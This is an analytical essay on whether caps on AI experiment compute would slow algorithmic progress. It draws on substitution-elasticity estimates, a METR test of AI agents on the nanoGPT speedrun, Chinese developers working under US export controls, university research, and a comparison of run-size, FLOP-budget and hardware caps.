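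Suppose a cap cuts experiment compute, K, from 1 to 0.1 while labour, L, stays at 1. With ρ at −0.2, K^ρ rises to 1.585 and L^ρ stays at 1. Their average is 1.292, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −5, gives a research pace, R, of 0.28. To bring R back to 1, the average must return to 1, so L^ρ has to fall to 0.415, which takes 81 times as much labour.

| ρ | Pace with a tenth of the compute | Labour needed to restore the pace | Level of K below which no labour is enough |
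|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | No amount is enough | 1/2 |
| −0.4 | 0.24 | No amount is enough | About 1/6 |
| −0.2 | 0.28 | 81 times | 1/32 |
| −0.1 | 0.30 | 20 times | 1/1,024 |
| Near 0 | 0.32 | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 3 times | None |

The last column follows because, when ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows but never reaches it. If half of K^ρ is more than 1, the pace stays below today's however many researchers the laboratory adds. With ρ at −0.2, this happens once K falls below 1/32.

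The cap's initial effect depends only moderately on ρ, since a tenfold cut in experiment compute leaves between 18% and 43% of the original pace across the table. The labour needed to restore that pace varies much more, from three times today's level to cases where no amount would be enough. The value of ρ therefore matters mainly for how much of the slowdown remains once laboratories have had time to hire more researchers.

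The formula's equal weights are also an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget well, each input's weight equals its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two thirds, a tenfold cut in compute reduces the pace to 0.19 of its original level with ρ at −0.2 and to 0.22 with ρ near 0. Restoring the pace takes 100 times the labour with ρ near 0. With ρ at −0.2, no amount of labour is enough, because the minimum compute needed rises from 1/32 to about 1/8 of the original amount.

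Progress may also respond less than proportionally to research effort, because people working in parallel can duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a parameter for this duplication. If progress grows with the square root of R, a fall in R to 0.28 cuts progress only to 0.53, but the labour needed for a full recovery stays the same.

Including research labour in a forecast can make little difference to the result. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out labour, but an appendix adds it with a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. However, that calculation slows training compute as well as experiment compute, and researchers cannot make up for smaller training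 runs by choosing their experiments better. Labour could make up for more of the slowdown if only experiments were capped.

### The case that labour can replace most experiments

The formula came into this debate from the dispute over a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics at Epoch AI used ρ = −0.4, which comes from a 2014 study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and a fixed supply of compute, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress only about six times faster than today. In his research note for Forethought, Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. The maximum speed-up is about 2 times at the low end of that range and about 100 times at the high end.

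A regulator can use the same numbers to work out how deep a cut in compute has to be. If unlimited labour could speed up research 32-fold with today's compute, then with 1/32 of the compute it could at best match today's pace. Similarly, if brilliant AI researchers could make progress 30 times faster on existing chips, a laboratory with enough of them could make up for almost any cut of less than 30-fold.

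Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. They suggested running smaller experiments, improving every part of the software and stopping runs early. He expects manufacturing data to exaggerate the bottleneck because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0.

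Several of his arguments carry over to a cap, some with a twist:

- Estimates of ρ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. A severe cap would change that ratio by a factor of ten or a thousand, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The true effect could be milder than the formula implies, but it could also be harsher.
- Over longer periods, estimates of ρ are higher, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A cap would then slow research most in its first months. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks, but a laboratory staffed by people would presumably need much longer.
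- The estimates count workers and ignore how good they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that research would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. In the formula, labour that much better would offset an 11-fold cut in compute with ρ at −0.2, or a 36-fold cut with ρ near 0. That is a large effect to rest on eight guesses.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive every year.

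Davidson also questions whether research is limited by its scarcest input. There may be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small runs, improving the data or building better software around a finished model, and developers need only one that works with little compute. Whether this helps depends on how the improvements combine. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, each using half of the total compute. If researchers make only the second process 100 times more efficient, the total falls by a factor of just under two. Under a cap, researchers would move to whatever they can test with little compute, and in this case they would soon run out of useful things to do there.

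Critics have also attacked the formula. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2012, and research labour perhaps a thousandfold. If the two inputs were in balance in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, labour would now be so scarce relative to compute that doubling experiment compute would speed up research by less than 1%. Companies spend billions on research chips, so they evidently expect a larger benefit. Davidson accepts that this counts against the simple formula with a strongly negative ρ.

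It counts for less if researchers need experiments of a certain size relative to the largest models. Suppose a useful experiment takes at least 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. Because frontier runs have grown so much, the number of such experiments that a company can run has hardly grown, and a shortage of them could still hold back research. Davidson replies that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet progress has not slowed. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because a company whose spending on each model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still use half of its compute for 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of its total compute, as it did before.

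### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions of the formula on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). σ is above 1 if the inputs are substitutes, below 1 if they are complements, and 0 if neither can replace the other at all.

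Their method infers σ from how companies responded to prices. Over the decade, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company keeps its costs down, its compute per employee should grow in a way that depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company buys about three times as much compute per employee when σ is 0.5, ten times as much when σ is 1, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. In the data, compute per employee grew much faster than the relative price of compute fell. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

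In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a constant. The constant reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, the constant is 1,000. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because frontier runs grew faster than computing became cheaper, yet companies kept buying them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

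| | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, allowing for errors in the data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Pace after a tenfold cut in the input | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Labour needed to restore the pace | 2.5 times | No amount is enough |

*The last two rows apply the formula with equal weights and treat the negative estimate as zero.*

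A cap on experiments would have almost no effect in the long run if the first column is right, and would be extremely effective if the second is right. Neither estimate is credible at face value. With σ at 2.58, a laboratory with no experiment compute would still make progress at about a third of today's pace, which is hard to believe because researchers in this field find out what works by running experiments. The estimate may hold for modest changes in the ratio of labour to compute, but it cannot hold for a severe cap.

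The second estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Under this assumption, research compute drops out of the regression because training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of σ then depends only on how the number of employees moved with prices, not on how companies adjusted their experiments. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimate if it was constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade could produce almost any value.

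Other weaknesses affect both versions. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. The data contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Even if the assumption about research compute were correct, the standard error of 0.42 would be consistent with a σ of about 0.7, the manufacturing value the sceptics started with. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

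Statistics aside, the choice between the two versions depends on whether experiments have to grow as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu note that controlling for training compute changed the first estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. That favours the second version, though the way they constructed research compute weakens this evidence too. The experiments on transfer across scale suggest that the need for larger experiments varies by type of improvement, since small runs are a much better guide to optimizers than to reinforcement learning.

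Whitfill and Wu treat the constant for extrapolation as fixed, so it has no effect on their estimate of σ. But additional researchers could change it, since learning to extrapolate is one of the main things they could work on. If they found a way to trust runs a tenth as large as before, the laboratory could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. That would cancel a tenfold cut in compute even if experiments and labour were perfect complements. Better judgment about which ideas to try could offset a cut in the same way. If one idea in ten works today, though, even perfect judgment could eliminate only nine experiments in ten.

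The second version counts experiments relative to the size of frontier runs. It therefore implies that if a government cut research compute and the size of training runs tenfold together, the number of near-frontier experiments would stay the same and algorithmic research would not slow. This is somewhat plausible, because a laboratory that is allowed to train only small models needs to confirm its methods only in small models. A cap on experiments would slow research most if companies could keep training models at the present frontier but had to choose methods for them without large tests.

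### Measuring it directly

Better statistics on company budgets would help, but they would still describe companies that choose their own mix of researchers and chips. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the field had already learned most of what it could from such data and should run experiments on research itself. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could do this with their own teams and also vary the amount of labour. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents instead of human researchers. Their least expensive proposal is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

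The survey would be easy to run, but a factor of two is too small to settle the question. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour raises the pace to 1.40 with ρ at −0.2, to 1.41 near 0, and to 1.46 with ρ at 0.5. No manager could tell these apart. A much deeper cut in compute separates them clearly:

| Compute given to the team | Pace, ρ = −0.2 | Pace, ρ near 0 | Pace, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
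| A half | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| A tenth | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| A hundredth | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A useful trial would therefore give some teams a hundredth of their normal compute. Their chips would cost little, and the main expense would be months of work by skilled people whose employer was deliberately holding them back. The company would also need many teams, because discoveries come irregularly and some researchers are far better than others.

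Even then, the result would probably understate the effect of a real cap, because teams short of compute could still learn what their better-equipped colleagues had found. Under a cap that applied to everyone, there would be no such colleagues. Ho and Whitfill also point out that only someone with enough compute for a frontier training run can test whether a discovery holds at that scale.

### AI researchers need compute too

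AI systems that do research could add far more labour than hiring could. With ρ near 0, a laboratory needs ten times its present labour to make up for a tenfold cut in experiments. It could not find that many good people, but it might be able to run that many agents. But these agents run on chips, so their effect depends on whether the cap covers the compute used to run them or only the compute used for experiments.

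A laboratory where AI systems do all the research might have 1,000 chips, with 500 used for experiments and 500 to run its AI researchers. If a cap on all research compute leaves it with 100 chips, it can still split them evenly. Both inputs then fall to a tenth, and in this formula R also falls to exactly a tenth, however well labour can replace experiments (that is, whatever the value of ρ). If the cap instead limits only experiments, to 50 chips, the laboratory can move the other 450 to AI researchers and almost double its labour. The pace of research is then 0.35 of its original level with ρ at −0.2, 0.44 with ρ near 0 and 0.72 with ρ at 0.5.

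Real laboratories still have human researchers, who don't need chips to think, so a cap on all research compute would hurt them somewhat less than this. But the share of research compute that goes to AI labour is rising fast. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, and OpenAI does not say what it is now. The growth suggests that OpenAI's managers now see AI labour as a serious competing use for the chips that run experiments. It doesn't show that experiments shrank, because OpenAI's total supply of chips was also growing. OpenAI cautions that measures of adoption like this one do not on their own measure research progress.

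Estimates of how much AI systems add to research are rough. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. In *Notes*, published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code plausibly means that its researchers have become more than twice as productive. METR urges caution about all such self-reports. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, even a further fourfold increase in effective labour, with no extra chips to run it, would offset only a threefold to fourfold cut in experiments. Labour would have to grow much more to offset a severe cap.

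### What agents achieved on nanoGPT

Surveys cannot show whether AI labour reduces the need for experiments or adds to it. METR (2026) measured spending on both AI labour and experiments in the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon optimizer. METR gave AI agents the record recipe from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and let each agent spend up to $10,000 over five days to make it faster. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100s for its experiments.

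To compare the agents with people, METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the contest and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, costing roughly $2,500. It then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would have achieved the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent would have achieved more. The horizons ranged from zero for two older models to $3,300 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. After checking the results, METR found that Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%.

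The agents improved quickly at first, but their gains flattened once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Much of their work was making small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants, and the contest's maintainer judged only about half of its measured improvement worth adopting. The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs a person $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

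For a cap, how the money was divided is more interesting than the horizon. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and set 25 records between them, at about $280 per record. They usually worked on a single H100 until the final test. An agent that used its whole budget spent at least $7,000 on experiments for the equivalent of one or two human contributions. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, Barnett's example cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month would cover the experiments for about five human records a month, while the experiments in one full agent run would use at least five months' allowance.

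In this test, people got much more out of each experiment than AI systems did. METR attributes part of the difference to its own setup, since agents with 32 chips always available had no reason to use them sparingly. It doubts that a more efficient setup would have led to much larger improvements. Nobody has tested how the agents would perform with strict limits on experiments, which would show more directly whether AI labour can replace compute.

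One of the human contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is easy to believe for nanoGPT, where a test takes less than two minutes. METR also found that the human effort behind each 1% improvement stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. But when tests are this quick, more labour naturally produces more discoveries. METR notes that some improvements to frontier models may not show up clearly until a company has spent millions of dollars on training, and a shortage of compute could matter much more in those cases.

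The test is also dated. The Decoder, a news site, points out that it measured AI systems working alone, although people usually work with them, and that more capable models have since appeared. On OpenAI's nanoGPT evaluation from July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 2.65%, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 9.69% and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra 14.5%. These scores are not comparable with METR's, which put GPT-5.5 at about 1%, and oddly, the cheaper model did better than the flagship. Still, the jump between generations is large enough that the plateau METR found may already have moved.

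Newer AI systems may also be better at choosing what to test. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of decisions that models and human researchers made about AI research. Anthropic's 2025 models beat the humans half of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. If that carries over to the choice of experiments, AI labour will waste less compute than it did on nanoGPT.

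AI labour already seems useful where testing takes little compute. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol made several improvements on its own to how efficiently the company runs its models. Such improvements let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so AI labour could grow even under a cap that counts inference.

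## What developers short of chips have achieved

Chinese developers have worked under US export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. They are the nearest substitute for a trial in which a company gives some of its teams a hundredth of their usual compute, which no company has run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. University groups have far fewer chips than these companies. Chinese companies and universities have both produced widely used methods, but they could learn from developers with more compute while doing so.

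### How DeepSeek saved operations and memory

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's V3. According to its December 2024 technical report, training took 2.79 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million for training. The figure excludes earlier research and ablations, for which DeepSeek gave no total.

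V3 saves operations with a fine-grained mixture of experts. Suppose each layer has 16 sub-networks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token, which allows 120 pairs. Splitting every expert into four smaller ones and using eight of the 64 takes the same number of operations but allows 4.4 billion combinations, so each expert can specialize more narrowly. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters. The drawback is that the experts sit on different machines, which creates traffic between chips. Because the H800's connections are slow, DeepSeek sends each token to at most four machines.

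Latent attention saves memory. For each token, every layer of V3 stores one short list of 576 numbers and reconstructs the token's keys and values from it. Ordinary attention would store the keys and values themselves, which would take 32,768 numbers with V3's dimensions. The saving lets a chip serve more users at once. It also helps research, because the chip can produce more of the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

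DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory needed to store them and roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Rounding errors might have spoiled the training, so the company first trained models of two sizes, once with each kind of number. The larger model had about 230 billion parameters and trained on about 0.9 trillion tokens. At both sizes, the prediction errors of the 8-bit and 16-bit versions differed by less than 0.25%.

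These methods help more with a shortage of chips than with a limit on operations. Low precision would help little under a FLOP cap, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as any other, but a mixture of experts would help under any limit. DeepSeek also needed large tests. One run of the larger model in the precision test took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than nine years of compute under Barnett's example cap of 10²¹ FLOP a month.

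### DeepSeek's models of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash in September. The training compute estimates below assume six operations per active parameter per token, which leaves out part of the computation for attention.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
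| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The company's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a further step in compressing memory. V4 merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, and in some layers the model uses only the most relevant merged entries for each new token. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token and 10% of the storage that V3.2 needed. V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory, though current chips calculate no faster with them than with 8-bit numbers.

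V4.1-Flash goes further (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). Groups of layers share the same stored entries, and most of a user's prompt passes through only the first half of the network. The model stores 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte instead of about 390 gigabytes. Scarcity may not be the only reason for this work, since the paper presents it as a way to lower the cost of running agents, which any developer with many users would want to do.

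DeepSeek's methods clearly kept improving. The base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. It used less than half the training compute, a gain of about 2.2×. The models were released four and a half months apart, so the rate would be about 8× a year, close to the higher estimates for the whole field. But V4-Flash, which beat V3.2 on most tests, used only about a quarter less compute than the original V3 had 16 months earlier. One pair of models can't establish a rate, and the release dates don't show when DeepSeek did the research.

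DeepSeek remains behind the frontier on the hardest work. In April, it estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind in reasoning. V4.1-Flash scores 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, slightly ahead of the 89.1% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores 31.2% and Opus 5 scores 51.8%. DeepSeek writes that further progress will depend on scaling up data, model size and reinforcement learning together. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, an October update of V4.1-Flash, is faster and gives shorter answers.

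### Signs that scarcity slows developers down

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

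The release dates are consistent with this. DeepSeek's website shows a gap of 16 months between V3 and the preview of V4, during which the company released updates to V3 and a reasoning model built on it (DeepSeek, 2025). A shortage of chips may also have affected V4's design. DeepSeek kept many partly tested components in V4 to reduce risk, which made the model complicated, and it admits that it doesn't fully understand why two of its fixes for unstable training work. A laboratory with more chips could have run more ablations at full size, although rich companies also release models they don't fully understand.

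Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, but that K4 may not appear until mid-2027 because computing power inside China cannot make up the shortfall.

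The threat comes from a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a license to send US chips to a foreign data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. Existing data centers have 90 days to apply. Moonshot has rented more capacity in Europe and reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

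A longer gap between releases need not mean slower algorithmic research. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s deliver about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP a month. With that much compute, a laboratory could repeat the published experiments behind a typical 2024 innovation about six times a month, but would need 13 months to train V4-Pro once. Moonshot's estimate is also a forecast, made within days of the rule. It concerns a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

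Z.ai's experience is just as ambiguous. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the source expected the chip rule to prolong it. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai was improving its methods even though its flagship was late.

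### A loose limit by the standard of a strict cap

The controls left Chinese developers with far more compute than a strict cap would. V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, about 400 times as many chips as the five H100s in Barnett's example of a hardware cap. Training V4-Pro would take about 800 years under his example FLOP cap, and eight years even with the output of 100 H100s.

Foreign data centers loosened the limit further. KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Domestic chips increasingly add to the supply. According to a Shenzhen government statement reported in James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026), the team used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to post-train the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026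 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

China's experience therefore shows what developers can do with thousands of chips and roughly a tenth of a leader's compute. A cap of a few thousand chips per developer would probably permit research like DeepSeek's, but China's experience provides very little evidence about the effects of a cap of five chips.

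### Learning from the leader

Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers' overall lag in capability had not changed much by April 2026, although a developer with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute ought to fall steadily further behind. In the standard formula for combining labour and compute, with ρ between −0.2 and 0, such a developer would do research at about 0.3 of the leader's pace. If the leader's algorithms improved tenfold a year, the follower's would improve only about twofold, and the efficiency gap would grow by a factor of five every year.

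Either researchers can make up for missing experiments better than the formula implies, or followers get much of their progress from leaders. There is good evidence that followers learn from others. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside the company, and he thinks the count overstates DeepSeek's share because developers tend to cite their own work. OpenAI's success with reasoning models also helped DeepSeek, which could commit its chips to reinforcement learning knowing that the approach worked. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, as a speculative guess, that o1 took ten times as much.

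Epoch AI doubts that copying is enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. Rich companies can copy too, because they read DeepSeek's papers. A copied method also takes time to reproduce and then needs a new training run. Followers still run many experiments, as the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the companies with the most compute can probably also hire more of the best people, which complicates the comparison.

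Distillation takes even less compute than copying a method. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distill R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that output once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a month's allowance under Barnett's example cap. After distillation from R1, Alibaba's Qwen model of that size scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Smaller models learn less from distillation, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

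Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing so on an industrial scale. The same month, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were part of such efforts. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's performance to its own improvements to the model's architecture. Reuters also quoted a US official who considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

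The companies' reactions suggest that access to other developers' model outputs matters a good deal to some of them. Z.ai's delay is one example. Another is Moonshot, which switched to distilling from Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips and Tokens* describes the loss of chips and model outputs as a joint threat to Chinese developers. Because both losses came at once, later delays will be hard to attribute to either.

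But distillation cannot explain latent attention or V4.1's compressed memory. Training on a model's answers transfers some of its abilities but reveals little about how to build a more efficient network. The published methods are therefore good evidence of independent research, even though distillation makes Chinese test scores a poor measure of it.

### University research on small budgets

University groups use amounts of compute much closer to what a strict cap would allow. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh developed RMSNorm, a simple way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, which DeepSeek still uses in V4.1-Flash. It took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Barnett's catalogue. FlashAttention, developed mainly at Stanford, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP on hardware equal to about two and a half H100s. Both would have fitted under Barnett's example caps on FLOP and hardware.

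Universities can also reconstruct what companies have done. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 at competition mathematics. However, Alibaba had already used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the Qwen model, about 350,000 times as much.

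These groups did the part of the work that took little compute. Companies did the rest, either by training the model a group started from or by testing the group's idea in much larger models. Meta and DeepSeek, for example, showed that RMSNorm works in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Under a universal cap, universities could carry on much as before, but nobody would run those larger tests for them.

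### Export controls and a cap on everyone

Barnett inferred in 2025 that US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they probably already had enough hardware. DeepSeek's work since then mostly supports this. The reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because they concern the release of large models and were partly caused by the loss of model outputs. His conclusion may hold less well in future, because the 1,000 H100s he projects for the median innovation in 2028 exceed the 750 that a foreign data center can now provide to Chinese companies without a license.

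Even if he is right about export controls, a compute cap on all developers could work much better. A Chinese developer that skips an experiment can often wait to see what OpenAI or Google does. Under a universal cap, questions that need a large experiment would stay unanswered for everyone. DeepSeek might still have invented latent attention, but it would not have had o1 as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the chips. Epoch AI observes that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute.

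The gains from distillation would fade more gradually. Developers who lagged behind could keep learning, with little compute, from models trained before the cap, until they came close to the old frontier and had no stronger model to learn from.

Barnett suggests that a shortage of chips may also steer researchers towards methods that suit smaller systems, and DeepSeek's savings in operations and memory are consistent with that. These methods do the most to weaken a limit on training runs, so a cap on experiment compute that is loose enough to permit them could slow research overall and still make the training limit harder to maintain.

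## Which limits would reach experiments, and how much they would slow progress

A government could limit the size of any single training run, the operations a developer may perform each month, the chips it may use, or the total supply of chips. Some of these limits would barely affect experiments. The examples below assume a developer with OpenAI's resources at the end of 2025, when it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half its compute for research and training. At 40% utilization, that half delivers about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month.

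### Four kinds of limit

A ceiling on the size of single runs restricts research least. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. With only that ceiling, the developer could do 850 runs of the maximum size every month. Each of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²⁴ FLOP in total across its experiments, and the developer could repeat the published experiments behind all 36 more than 500 times a month. The ceiling would block confirmation runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, but those runs mostly matter for models that the ceiling would forbid anyway.

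Even a much lower limit of 10²² FLOP per run would still allow many experiments. It would have prevented DeepSeek's test of 8-bit training and Nvidia's largest comparison of optimizers, but Moonshot could still have done all the small runs behind its first estimate of Muon's gain, the largest of which took 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Scher and colleagues partly address this by counting a large hyperparameter search as one training run, so a sweep of 200 runs at 10²² FLOP each would exceed their 10²⁴ limit. But tests of 200 unrelated ideas would presumably count as 200 separate runs.

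A periodic FLOP budget restricts a developer's total compute. A budget of 10²³ FLOP a month would cut the example developer's research compute by a factor of 8,500. Barnett suggests that governments could enforce such budgets by allocating time in central data centers or by requiring chips that count their own operations and stop at the limit.

A hardware cap of 100 H100s allows the same number of operations per month, but it rules out different experiments. For example, ZeRO, one of the catalogued innovations, divides training memory among many chips. Its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. A ten-minute speed test on 50 H100s takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1% of even the strict budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month. Under a cap of five H100s, the same test would be impossible, and researchers would have to guess from five chips how the method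 behaves on 50.

This difference matters because some of these methods help people train one model across many small, separate groups of chips, which makes large training runs easier to hide. A hardware cap therefore protects chip monitoring in a way that a FLOP budget does not. But a hardware cap doesn't limit how long the permitted chips run, and 100 H100s deliver 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, enough for a run that the proposed treaty would ban.

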